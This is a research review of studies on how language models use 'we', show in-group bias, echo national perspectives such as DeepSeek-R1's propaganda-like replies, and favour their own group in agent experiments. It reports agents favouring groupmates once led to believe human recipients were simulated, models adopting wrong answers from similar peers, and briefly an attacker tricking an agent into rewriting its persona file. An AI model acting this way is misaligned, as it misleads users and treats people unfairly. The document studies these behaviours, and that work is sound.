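The clearest examples of a national "we" come from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict people's survey answers. The system prompt instructed each model to imagine being a citizen of a particular country. A second message contained a survey question and a real respondent's details, such as age, education and income. One question was whether the main standard for judging a work of art is that people like it. The model had to choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

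R1 often ignored the options. In one reply to the art question, it called the value of art multifaceted and continued, "In China, we adhere to the socialist core values". It praised the Communist Party's support for the arts and ended by saying what "we believe" about the best works. Qi and colleagues print this reply as an example of an invalid response, next to one on foreign aid that praises China just as warmly without using "we".

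The prompt told the model to imagine being Chinese, so the model was following instructions when it said "we" for China. But the prompt described a private person, so it doesn't explain why the reply sounds like a statement from a ministry of culture.

Qi and colleagues counted invalid responses, not pronouns. R1 gave invalid responses to the art question for 1,397 of 2,000 simulated people, while DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek built on the same base model, gave none. The 1,397 is an upper limit on how often R1 answered as "we", because responses were also invalid when R1 reasoned for too long to finish.

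Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) got similar replies in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, and they don't report telling the model to be Chinese. They asked R1 in Chinese about the challenges of regulating the internet. It began with the Party and the government, then wrote (in translation) "we always abide by laws and regulations". It also said that "we" protect citizens' rights and give the public better online services. Marjanović and colleagues describe this as the perspective of someone within China, but the "we" seems narrower, since most people in China do not regulate the internet. It is closer to the "we" that governing politicians in the German parliament used for the government. Asked in English, R1 discussed jurisdiction, censorship and free speech, and the published part of its answer contains no "we".

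The paper prints three more replies in Chinese on political subjects. In one, about which country will lead in AI, R1 wrote that "we believe" in China's progress under the Party's leadership, whereas in English it gave the United States a slight edge. The other two don't use "we" but still bring up Chinese policy. In one of them, R1 was asked whether the fictional country of Auroria should share clean energy technology with its hostile neighbour Gondoria, and it explained what China has always advocated, although the question didn't mention China.

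R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. It wrote none for the Chinese versions of the AI and Auroria questions, though it reasoned for 33 and 19 seconds on the English versions. The reply about art also had an empty reasoning section. R1 may have memorized official-sounding answers during post-training. Qi and colleagues also suspect censorship. But the missing reasoning is weak evidence, because R1 often skipped its reasoning in Chinese on ordinary cultural questions too.

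### What the language of the question changes

In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared R1 with OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini-high. They turned 1,200 news stories into general questions without names, places or dates, and asked each question in English, Simplified Chinese (the script of mainland China) and Traditional Chinese (the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong), with no system prompt. GPT-4o then labelled a reply as Chinese state propaganda if it found even slight signs on any of five measures, such as slogans or one-sided sourcing, and labelled anti-US sentiment separately.

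| Label and model | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda, DeepSeek-R1 | 6.83% | 2.42% | 0.08% |
| Propaganda, o3-mini-high | 4.83% | 1.58% | 0.17% |
| Anti-US sentiment, DeepSeek-R1 | 5.00% | 2.42% | 0.42% |
| Anti-US sentiment, o3-mini-high | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures measure the content of a reply, whatever pronouns it uses. R1's reply on foreign aid would probably count as propaganda even if it never said "we", while a football fan's "We are world champions" would not.

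The table helps separate the effect of the language from the effect of the model. Between English and Simplified Chinese, the propaganda rate rises from 0.08% to 6.83% for R1 (6.75 percentage points) and from 0.17% to 4.83% for o3-mini-high (4.66 points), so only 2.09 points of R1's rise are specific to R1. OpenAI has no obvious reason to promote the Chinese government, so most of the rise probably reflects the Chinese text that both models learned from. Anti-US sentiment, however, does not rise for o3-mini-high, so R1's entire increase of 4.58 points is specific to R1. The study tested only one model from each country, so it can't show that Chinese models in general behave this way.

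Simplified and Traditional Chinese are mostly used to write the same language, yet both models produced propaganda about two thirds less often in Traditional Chinese. The models' answers seem to depend on whose writing a question resembles as well as its language.

A human annotator agreed with GPT-4o's propaganda labels on 56 of 60 replies from R1 and 58 of 60 from o3-mini-high. These figures combine the languages, so GPT-4o could still be more likely to detect slogans in Chinese than in English.

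The language of the question also matters outside China. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models (five Chinese, five American and one European) in 12 languages about inventions that more than one country claims. The Russian physicist Alexander Popov appeared in 85% of answers about the radio when the question was in Russian and 48% when it was in another language, which means that Russian multiplied the odds of a mention by about six. Popov is an extreme case. Across all the inventors, asking in the language of the country that claims them multiplied the odds by 1.8, after adjusting for factors such as the length of the answer. For the aeroplane, the share of answers that mentioned the aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont rose by 15 percentage points in Portuguese, while the Wright brothers appeared in nearly every answer in every language.

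Guey and colleagues call this a computational form of "banal nationalism". The term comes from Michael Billig, who worked with Tajfel on the 1973 minimal-group experiment, and refers to routine, barely noticed reminders of the nation. They say they are not claiming that models have national loyalties. A model can mention Popov without writing "our Popov", and a Russian reader may well want to hear about him.

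A model's perspective does not always match that of its developer's country. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) compared models' answers with measured cultural values in the United States and China, and found that DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 were close to the United States. The only model close to China was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 when prompted in Simplified Chinese. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) also found that Chinese models lean towards American values. On one moral questionnaire, Chinese models leaned that way less than American models did, but only when the researchers gave the models personas.

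The developer may matter more on particular topics. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared how DeepSeek and four American models rated the acceptability of various actions. DeepSeek differed more from the American models on Mandarin prompts about institutions than on Mandarin prompts about other subjects or English prompts about institutions. The paper attributes this pattern to politically motivated moderation of topics close to corruption and government, which is plausible, but DeepSeek was the only Chinese model tested.

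American models have a home perspective too. *Echoes of Power* (Pacheco, Cavalini and Comarela, 2025) compared the answers of ChatGPT and DeepSeek's R1 to 50 geopolitical questions in English. Both models showed biases that reflected their home countries, though their answers agreed more than the researchers had expected. R1 did not answer six questions, including whether Taiwan belongs to China. DeepSeek's website sometimes began to show a reply and then replaced it with a suggestion to change the subject, so some of the control seems to happen outside the model.

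None of this work counts pronouns, and no published study appears to have measured how often any model uses "we" to refer to a country. The American equivalent of R1's replies would be an answer about the US Constitution that mentions "our founding fathers". Models probably write this sometimes, because so much English text online is American.

### Moltbook and "we agents"

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools and files. Moltbook, launched in January 2026, is a Reddit-like site where only AI agents are supposed to post and humans may only watch. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* that the site had over 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February. They sorted about 106,000 English posts from its first days by topic, and 31% were about consciousness and the identity of agents. New arrivals often announced that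 they had "hatched". One agent asked for votes to help find its owner a girlfriend and added, "we are the content moderators of our own training".

Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, developed a rule for when such a post makes a strong claim on behalf of AI agents as a group. It has four parts, each scored 1 or 0:

- **A, identification:** the author explicitly writes as one of a group of AI agents, as in "we agents".
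- **B, commonality:** the post says that agents share some circumstance or fate.
- **C, boundary:** it contrasts agents with others, such as humans, AI companies or courts.
- **D, normative claim:** it says what agents deserve, owe or should fear.

The rule combines these as

strong claim = A × [B + C + D ≥ 2] × [no exclusion applies]

where a true bracket counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The exclusions cover greetings, role play, a "we" that means an agent and its user, and vague plurals such as "our community".

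Suppose an agent posts: "A court says companies may delete an agent's files without notice. We agents all wake up with nothing but those files. The companies back up their own records, and they owe us a warning." "We agents" satisfies A, waking up with nothing but files satisfies B, the contrast with the companies satisfies C, and the demand for a warning satisfies D, so this is a strong claim. The table applies the rule to shorter invented posts.

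| Invented post | A | B | C | D | Strong claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We agents all wake up with nothing but our files." | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| "We agents all depend on files that the companies can delete and we can't protect." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| "We agents deserve a warning before anyone deletes our files." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| "My user and I backed up our files this morning." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No, "we" is an agent and its user |

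The post about files that companies can delete contains no demand, and it could be true. Unlike a chatbot's "our bodies", an agent's "we agents" is literally accurate. A strong claim therefore doesn't necessarily show solidarity, let alone that the agent would give other agents more points or protect them from shutdown. The post about deserving a warning is borderline because a coder who read "our files" as a shared circumstance would set B to 1 and count the claim as strong.

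Cha and Kim's main analysis covers 1,362 posts by 227 authors over 15 days in April and May 2026. Most of the posts are about court rulings, security breaches or AI releases. Only 78 posts, by 26 authors (11%), contained a strong claim. Two authors made 44% of the strong claims, and five made 62%.

Strong claims appeared in 11.9% of posts about legal events and 3.0% of posts about no particular event, but one author wrote 13 of the 28 legal claims. Without those 13, the rate for legal events would be about 7% (15 of at most 223 posts). When Cha and Kim allowed for the similarity between posts by the same author, the difference was no longer statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that agents were responding as a group to threats to their rights. Cha and Kim conclude that the claims come from a few "frame entrepreneurs", a term for people who turn events into causes for a group.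 Posts with strong claims also received no more comments than comparable posts, so there is little sign that other agents rallied to them.

The counts are uncertain. One language model, Qwen3.5, coded all the posts, and another, Claude Sonnet, rechecked a sample of 100. Their agreement on strong claims, corrected for chance, was 0.37 out of 1. They agreed fairly well on whether a post identified with AI agents (0.72) but much less on whether it made a normative claim (0.41). Of 50 posts that Qwen had marked as strong, Claude confirmed 19, and it found no new ones. At that rate, about 30 of the 78 posts Qwen marked as strong would remain. No human coded a sample to check which model was right.

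Cha and Kim also could not verify that the accounts were non-human, and one operator may run several of them. Lewis (2026) argues in *Autoreflection* that the technical traces of three Moltbook agents rule out direct human control. Even if so, a human may still have chosen each agent's character. Many agents on the site run on OpenClaw, which loads a description of the agent's character from a file called SOUL.md each time the agent starts running. The user can edit this file, and an attacker may be able to trick the agent into changing it. If the file says "You speak up for agents everywhere", the agent's "we" comes at least partly from whoever wrote that line.

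### Finding out whose "we" it is

R1's national "we" could come from the persona in the prompt, the language of the question or the model's training. The published replies suggest that neither a persona nor Chinese is necessary on its own. The reply about art had a persona, and its prompt was probably in English, the language Qi and colleagues used in their main runs. The reply about the internet was in Chinese and apparently had no persona. R1's published answers with neither cue contain no national "we". If R1 identified with China the way people identify with their country, the "we" should have appeared in some of those answers too. The official, government-like tone still most likely comes from R1's training, since neither a citizen persona nor the Chinese language requires it.

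A proper test would vary all three separately. Researchers could ask several Chinese and American models the same questions in Chinese and English, with and without a citizen persona, on subjects from cooking to censorship, and count how often "we" means the country or its government. They should also control the language of the answer. In Guey and colleagues' study, models replied in the language of the question 99.2% of the time, so the effect could come from reading Russian or from writing it. Asking in Russian for an answer in English would separate the two. The test should also use current models. Guey and colleagues' sample already included a DeepSeek V4 model, and R1's replies may be weak evidence of how V4 behaves.

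Because any language model can run an OpenClaw agent, researchers could run all 100 combinations of 20 SOUL.md files and five models on a private copy of Moltbook and show every agent the same news. If strong claims appear with the same files across models, they come from the prompt, but if they appear with the same models across files, they come from training. Some runs should use a blank file and a feed with no posts by other agents, because an agent may say "we agents" only after reading others who do. If most models still made strong claims under those conditions, a few unusual authors could not fully explain them.

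Cha and Kim regard the lack of a human comparison as the most important gap in their study. To measure how often humans write like this, researchers could adapt the four-part rule to nurses, for example, and apply it to a nurses' forum in the weeks after a court ruling on staffing. If about one in nine nurses made a strong claim and a few nurses made most of the claims, Moltbook's agents would be behaving much like this human group.

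## How "we" and "they" change what models write

DeepSeek's "we" referred to China, and the "we" on Moltbook referred to AI agents. The prompt "We are" on its own names no group, so the model has to make up the rest. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) compared what models write after "We are" with what they write after "They are". Nearly all the models that could continue these bare words wrote positive sentences more often after "We are" and negative sentences more often after "They are".

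### Two thousand sentences per model

The study covered 77 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to models of early 2024, so its results are now mostly of historical interest. The main figures come from the 56 models that could continue the words "We are" and "They are" on their own. The researchers collected 1,000 usable sentences per phrase from each of these models. They discarded very short sentences and any that shared five consecutive words with another, which usually removed 40 to 70% of the output.

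A separate network, trained to judge the tone of tweets, labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression for each model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁ × we + β₂ × variety + β₃ × length

Here p is the probability that a sentence is positive, and "we" is 1 for "We are" and 0 for "They are". Variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The regression includes variety and length because repetitive or rambling text might affect the labels. The main result is the odds ratio, e^β₁. A second regression did the same for negative sentences, with "They are" coded as 1.

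Across the 56 models, the odds of a sentence being positive were 1.93 times as high when it was about "us" as when it was about "them", and the odds of it being negative were 2.15 times as high when it was about "them". Hu and colleagues describe these differences as 93% and 115% "more likely". Four models showed no significant gap in positive sentences, and six showed none in negative sentences. Ten other ways of measuring sentiment gave broadly similar results.

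### What an odds ratio says

"93% more likely" is a loose description, because the 93% refers to odds rather than probability. The odds of a positive sentence are the number of positive sentences divided by the number of all other sentences. The 2023 preprint by Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, which has the same title, gives the counts for the smallest GPT-2 model.

| Prompt | Positive | Not positive | Probability | Odds |
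|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We are" | 482 | 518 | 48.2% | 0.93 |
| "They are" | 271 | 729 | 27.1% | 0.37 |
| "We are" divided by "They are" | | | 1.78 | 2.50 |

"We are" sentences had a 78% higher probability of being positive than "They are" sentences, and their odds of being positive were 150% higher, an odds ratio of 2.50. The regression, which adjusts for variety and length, gives an odds ratio of 2.53.

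The same caution applies to the main result. If 30% of "They are" sentences are positive, an odds ratio of 1.93 means that about 45% of "We are" sentences are positive, which is about 1.5 times the share. An odds ratio is closer to the ratio of the percentages when the outcome is rare. If 10% of "We are" sentences are negative, an odds ratio of 2.15 means that about 19% of "They are" sentences are negative, which is nearly twice the share.

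An odds ratio can also be large because the outcome is rare in one of the two groups being compared. LLaMA-13B, an early model from Meta, had an odds ratio of 7.90 for negative sentences about "them", against 2.34 for the small GPT-2. Yet only 141 of LLaMA's 1,000 "They are" sentences were negative, compared with 275 of GPT-2's. LLaMA's ratio was so high because just 20 of its "We are" sentences were negative, so it would be misleading to call LLaMA the more hostile model.

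### The same gap in human text

Human writing on the web has a similar gap. In four collections of text commonly used for pre-training, the odds of a sentence being positive were 1.68 times as high for sentences about "us" as for those about "them", and the odds of being negative were 1.70 times as high for sentences about "them". Gates Cambridge's *Are AI models as divided as we are?*, a summary by the researchers, gives an increase of about 70% for the models too, but the paper's pooled figure for negative sentences from models is 115%.

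Tested individually, 44 of the 56 models did not differ significantly from the human text on positive sentences, and 42 did not on negative ones. Small differences could have been missed, since they are hard to detect with 2,000 sentences per model. When Hu and colleagues pooled all the data in the preprint, both gaps were significantly larger in the models than in human text.

The negative sentences about "them" are also probably not all hostile. "They are starving" is negative but probably sympathetic, and one model's "We are" sentence counted as negative because it apologised for an inconvenience. Many "We are" sentences sound like company websites. When the researchers simply asked GPT-4 to finish a sentence starting with "we are", it wrote sentences such as "We are always ready to assist you."

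The topic of a sentence explains some of the gap but not most of it. The researchers sorted sentences from 51 models into 60 topics and added topic to the regression. "We" sentences were still more positive in 44 models, and "they" sentences were still more negative in 37. The researchers also named the group, with prompts such as "As women, we are" and "As women, they are", and the small GPT-2 still showed similar gaps. The group was the same in both prompts, so the tone depended on whether the speaker seemed to belong to it.

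### Chat models and later replications

Chat models often reply to a bare "We are" by asking the user to finish the sentence, so the researchers gave them a random sentence from the web as context and asked for a sentence starting with "We are" or "They are". The gaps between the two kinds of sentence were mostly smaller, and for GPT-4 they disappeared, with odds ratios of 1.04 and 1.00.

Some of this reduction may come from the different prompt. A few models could handle both prompts, and their results differed considerably between the two. For Google's Gemma-7B-IT, the odds ratio for negative sentences about "them" was 8.66 with the bare prompt and 1.27 with the longer one. For text-bison, another Google model, the odds ratio for positive sentences rose from 0.96 with the bare prompt to 1.54 with the longer one. A fairer comparison used the bare prompt for three model families before and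 after they were trained to follow instructions. The training reduced the negative gap but had no clear effect on the positive one.

More recent models show smaller gaps in the same direction. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, on 297,600 Mandarin responses. Nearly all the odds ratios were above 1, but many were between 1.0 and 1.2. An odds ratio of 1.1 would raise a 30% share of positive sentences only to about 32%. Models with only pre-training were considerably more negative about "them". Three of the researchers checked 200 of the automatic sentiment labels and agreed with 83.5% of them, so the direction of these small effects is more certain than their size.

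Written Mandarin has a default "they" and a feminine "they", which sound the same. In several models, the feminine form led to text that an automatic tool rated as more toxic, even where the sentiment hardly differed. Researchers would miss this difference if they treated "they" as a single out-group.

The Mandarin study used only *wǒmen* for "we", so it did not test clusivity (whether "we" includes the listener). Cysouw gives *wǒmen* as the exclusive form, although many speakers use it for both meanings. Adding *zámen*, which includes the listener, would show whether models write more warmly about a "we" that the reader belongs to.

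*Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in models including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-3.1. No published study appears to have repeated the test on the leading models of late 2026.

### Partisan tweets and real conversations

To test how much the training text matters, Hu and colleagues trained 12 small models further on tweets by American Republicans or Democrats. The Republican version of the smallest GPT-2 then wrote "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America", and the Democratic version wrote that "they" were "just as despicable as Trump supporters". The table compares the odds ratios from this experiment with those from the study's other sources.

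| Source of the sentences | "We are" and positive | "They are" and negative |
|---|---|---|
| Human web text | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| 56 models, bare prompt | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| 12 models before partisan training | 1.86 | 1.83 |
| The same 12 models afterwards | 4.61 | 6.50 |
| Models in real conversations | 1.80 | 1.57 |
| Users in real conversations | 1.86 | 2.58 |

After partisan training, the models wrote less positively about both "us" and "them", but the drop was larger for "them".

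The researchers then filtered the tweets before training the small GPT-2 on them. Removing half of the positive sentences about "us", the negative sentences about "them", or both reduced the gaps only modestly. Removing all of one kind reduced them further. Removing all of both kinds brought the gaps to about the original GPT-2's level or lower, and the positive gap almost vanished.

These experiments show that the training text can produce the gap and that filtering can prevent it. But the filter removed the kinds of sentences that the test counts, so it would have been more surprising if the gap had remained. The results don't show that the model first identified with Republicans and then stopped.

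The figures for real conversations come from two public collections of chats, with 20,754 sentences by models and 4,641 by users. They make it less likely that odd prompts alone explain the gap. However, the researchers counted every sentence that began with "We are" or "They are", whatever the user had asked for. If a user asks for a bakery's website and the model writes "We are proud of our bread", the "we" refers to the bakery. To find out how the assistant persona talks about its own groups, researchers would have to separate text written in someone else's voice from sentences in which the chatbot speaks for itself.

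### Looking for the gap inside models

In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model responsible for the gap. They tested two GPT-2 models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on 660 prompts covering 165 identities. They calculated a score by taking the probability that the next word is happy and subtracting the probability that it is unhappy, counting only the most likely words. They then estimated how much this score would change if a single connection between two components carried activations from an altered prompt.

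The most influential connections were mainly in the middle and later layers. Replacing the activations in the top 1% reduced Llama 3's score by 35.6%, compared with 9.9% for the same number of random connections. The replacement also made the model worse at judging grammar, continuing everyday stories and predicting text, so these connections do more than separate "us" from "them". After further training on Shakespeare, only 2% of Llama 2's top connections for in-group prompts still ranked at the top.

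The experiment provides limited evidence about pronouns, because the altered prompt in its main version replaced the identity with a meaningless string such as "abc" and kept "we" or "they". The connections it found therefore reflect the effect of naming an identity, and not necessarily the effect of changing the pronoun. The team also tried swapping the pronouns, but the connections they found that way reproduced the models' scores less well.

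Another problem is that all four models scored higher on "they" prompts than on "we" prompts, even though the paper defines a higher score as a more positive next word. Llama 3 scored 0.267 on "they" prompts and 0.233 on "we" prompts. The expected gap, with more positive text after "we", appeared only when the models wrote 30 tokens. Llama 3 then averaged 0.22 after "we" prompts and 0.17 after "they" prompts. The experiment may therefore have found connections that affect tone in general. Prama and colleagues say they are not claiming that models have social identities.

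### Giving a model a side

If researchers assign a model an identity, they know whom its "we" should include. Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024), in *I Am Not Them*, assigned identities to three chat models, including the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. In English, German and French, they told the model that it was a person who strongly valued individualism, and in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, that it valued collectivism. The models rated their agreement with 17 statements, such as "One should live one's life independently of others," from 1 to 9. The researchers presented each statement 100 times with the persona and 100 times without it.

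The personas raised agreement with matching values and lowered agreement with opposing ones, and the drop was about three times as large as the rise on average. In the clearest English examples, agreement with one individualist statement rose by 2.45 points, while agreement with one collectivist statement fell by 4.95.

Dong and colleagues interpret this as out-group bias, but the main personas described values without mentioning group membership. The English one described someone who gave "extremely more importance to Individualism" and put their own and their immediate family's needs first. A model that plays this person accurately will reject collectivist statements. The test also measured agreement with ideas, and someone can reject collectivism without disliking collectivists.

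*Persona Setting Pitfall* (2024), by much the same team, used explicit party identities with GPT-4o. Positive numbers mean agreement.

| Statements | No identity | Republican identity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 2.43 | −0.54 | −2.97 |
| Republican | −1.53 | 0.90 | +2.43 |

Here the model moved away from the other party only slightly more than it moved towards its assigned party. With a Democratic identity, its agreement with Republican statements fell by just 1.02, probably in part because it already disagreed with them. An "out-group bias" measured this way therefore depends on the model's starting views. The Republican identity also narrowed the gap between the two scores, because the model now leaned towards the Republicans, but less strongly than it had leaned towards the Democrats. The researchers present this as a possible way to reduce the model's Democratic lean.

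### A similar peer or a correct one

Favouring a group over the truth would be more serious than changing one's tone or opinions. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, tested this with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, using questions that have right answers. The experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers gave the model a one-sentence persona, such as a software engineer who values logic.
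2. The model answered a multiple-choice question alone.
3. It then saw answers from two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar persona, in random order. In the example prompt, they are a data scientist and an artist.
4. It answered again, with instructions not to show any reasoning.

A language model wrote the peers' personas at six levels of similarity, from 0 for completely unrelated to 1 for almost the same. The researchers treated levels from 0.6 upwards as the in-group and levels up to 0.4 as the out-group. When both peers were wrong in different ways, they measured favouritism as

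T = P(adopts the similar peer's answer) − P(adopts the dissimilar peer's answer)

On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, T for GPT-4o was 4.3 percentage points when the two peers were 0.2 apart in similarity and 20.8 points when they were 1.0 apart. The next table shows how often each model's final answer was right at the largest distance.

| Model | Both peers wrong | Only the dissimilar peer right | Only the similar peer right |
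|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5% | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 49.8% | 86.1% |

A correct answer from the similar peer raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 34.2 points and DeepSeek-V3's by 24.6, while one from the dissimilar peer raised GPT-4o's by only 5.2 and did not help DeepSeek-V3. Even so, when the similar peer was wrong, GPT-4o chose the right answer more often than not (58% of the time). At the smallest distance, accuracy was nearly the same whether the dissimilar peer (71.9%) or the similar peer (72.9%) was right.

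The models also adopted wrong answers from both similar and dissimilar peers. When GPT-4o saw only one peer's wrong answer to an MMLU-Pro question, it adopted that answer 38.3% of the time if the peer was similar and 30.8% if the peer was dissimilar. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 75.5% and 72.6%. Similarity had a much larger effect when the model had to choose between two peers.

Lei and colleagues say they analyse only cases where the model was right at first, but the results with one peer cannot all follow that rule. On HLE, a very hard set of questions, GPT-4o adopted a similar peer's wrong answer 70.3% of the time, but its error rate rose by only 13 points. If all its first answers had been right, the error rate would have risen by at least 70 points. Some of the "influence" therefore probably consists of cases where the model was wrong anyway.

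When the researchers also hid the peers' personas, T fell close to zero, and they concluded that identity drives the preference. The descriptions do matter, but hiding them also hides information about who is likely to know the answer. The artist in the example values "intuitive understanding over technical analysis", so trusting the data scientist on a physics question would be sensible. The personas in the full experiment were much more varied, which may have averaged out some of this effect. A more direct test would be to make the subject an artist too and see whether it still trusted the data scientist on physics. If it did, perceived expertise would explain its choice better than similarity.

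Several other results fit both explanations. GPT-4o showed more favouritism in subjects where it was less accurate (a correlation of −0.70 across 57 subjects), as one would expect if it used the personas to guess who was reliable. But it also gave more weight to similar peers on tasks with no definite right answer, where expertise should matter less. An instruction to judge answers only on accuracy greatly reduced the favouritism.

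*Truth or Tribe* also never told the model that it and the similar peer belonged to the same group; it varied only similarity. In 1973, Billig and Tajfel found that calling people a group mattered more than telling them they had similar tastes, so this experiment is closer to the weaker of their two conditions.

### Whose in-group is it?

All these findings have a simpler explanation than models having in-groups of their own. A prompt implies a certain kind of speaker, and the model continues the text as that speaker would. People who write "we" usually like the group they are describing, and party supporters often attack the other party. A model that has learned these habits will reproduce them for any group.

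This explanation fits the evidence better. The gap exists in human web text, and filtering the training data can remove most of it. The same GPT-2 model attacks Democrats after training on Republican tweets and Trump supporters after training on Democratic ones. GPT-4o moves towards whichever party researchers assign it. If the models had a settled in-group, it should have stayed the same through at least some of these changes. Savcisens (2025), in *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, a commentary on the study by Hu and colleagues, also attributes the bias to the training text, and the "as if" in the title seems about right.

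The evidence doesn't rule out that a chat model has an in-group, because most of these tests didn't include a group that the model itself might belong to. One could test this by asking a chat model to write short texts as an AI agent and as an accountant, with each speaker describing both AI agents and accountants. The table uses invented numbers to show what share of sentences would be positive if the model only imitated speakers.

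| Speaker | About AI agents | About accountants |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 60% ("we") | 40% ("they") |
| Accountant | 40% ("they") | 60% ("we") |

Both groups average 50% because the model writes more warmly about whichever group it calls "we". If it also favoured AI agents, it would write about them more warmly whoever was speaking, perhaps 70% of the time when the speaker was an agent and 50% when the speaker was an accountant, for an average of 60%. That extra warmth could come from internet text that describes AI agents more favourably than accountants, so the researchers should run the same prompts on the base model. If the extra warmth appeared only after post-training, it would come from the assistant persona rather than the accountant or agent that the model was asked to play.

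## How group labels change what models choose

When a model writes warmly about "us", it may just be imitating people who write that way. Researchers can learn more from its choices, because these leave another agent or a person better or worse off. In 2026, several teams gave models versions of the points-sharing task from Tajfel's minimal-group experiments.

### One choice with 13 options

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 64 agents into two groups. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and played pupils at the same school. In each round, an agent chose one of 13 columns. The column set how many points each of two other pupils got, and the agent itself got nothing. The table shows seven of the columns from one version of the task.

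| Column | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil in the agent's own group | 19 | 11 | 3 | −2 | −6 | −10 | −14 |
| Pupil in the other group | −14 | −10 | −6 | −2 | 3 | 11 | 19 |
| Total | 5 | 1 | −3 | −4 | −3 | 1 | 5 |

Column 7 treats the two pupils equally, taking 2 points from each. Column 1 favours the agent's own group, giving its groupmate 19 points and taking 14 from the other pupil. One agent chose column 7 when both pupils were in its own group and when both were in the other group, and called the choice fair each time. With one pupil from each group, it chose column 1, explaining, "I want to support my own group member the most".

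Choosing column 1 is ambiguous on its own, because its total is higher than column 7's. An agent that maximised only the total could choose either column 1 or column 13, and might use the group label to break the tie. Wang and colleagues also used two versions without this problem. In one, the total is 24 in every column but the last. In the other, favouritism lowers the total: column 1 gives the groupmate 12 points and takes 21 from the other pupil, while column 7 gives both of them 0.

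The next table shows the average column that agents chose in each version. Lower numbers mean more favouritism towards the agent's own group.

| Effect of favouritism on the total | Both pupils from the same group | One pupil from each group | One from each group, other group described as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it | 6.47–6.78 | 2.84 | 6.95 |
| Leaves it almost unchanged | 6.84–6.88 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
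| Lowers it | 6.72–6.78 | 4.67 | 6.73 |

The agents favoured their own group in all three versions, but less when the other pupil lost more points as a result. They did so even when it lowered the total number of points, so maximising that total cannot explain their choices.

Self-interest might explain some of these choices. The instructions told each agent that its own outcome depended on how others allocated points to it. Recipients never learned who had chosen for them, so they couldn't return the favour to a particular agent. An agent could still favour its groupmates because it expected them all to do the same, which is one of the rival explanations that Pinter and Greenwald list for the human results.

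### When the other group is human

Wang and colleagues then put all 64 agents in one group and told them that the other group was entirely human. The favouritism disappeared, as the last column of the table shows. Choices settled near the middle, whereas they had drifted further towards column 1 over the rounds when both groups were agents.

The favouritism returned when the researchers planted a false belief that the supposed humans were simulated. In the version where favouritism raises the total, the average column fell to between 2.2 and 6.2, depending on how they planted the belief. The average returned to near 7 when a filter stopped agents from storing unverified claims about who was human. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which restrains its favouritism only while it believes a human is involved.

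The paper's results are narrower than its title, which suggests that agents treat humans as an out-group. The agents did not favour their own group over recipients they took to be human. They did so once they had reason to think the recipients were simulated, which from their point of view was the same situation as in the first experiment. The danger is that an agent might mistake a real customer for another company's bot and offer them a worse deal than it would offer someone it recognised as a person.

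It is also unclear how much doubt this takes. Some of the notes that Wang and colleagues planted in agents' memories were tentative, such as a note that the trials looked more like a script than a live exchange. But the researchers designed these notes to push agents towards one answer, and did not separately test an agent with ordinary uncertainty, like one that receives an email and can't tell who wrote it. All their results come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

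Results from a very different task give some support to the idea that models make an exception for humans. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open models questions that they could answer correctly alone. They then asked each question again in a fresh conversation, after listing the responses of seven other participants, who all gave the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the models switched to that answer.

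| Groups | Wrong answer from own group | Wrong answer from other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |

Without any labels, the models switched 13.3% of the time. They switched significantly less often when the wrong answers came from the Green group or from GPT models, but not when they came from human participants. Training that rewards models for taking human input seriously may explain this difference. Soffer and colleagues also suggest a simpler explanation, that models assume unlabelled participants are human. If so, the human label would add no information, and only the AI label would change their behaviour.

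*Truth or Tribe* left open whether models treated a similar persona as a hint about who knew the subject. The Blue and Green group labels give no information about expertise, yet models still followed one colour about four times as often as the other.

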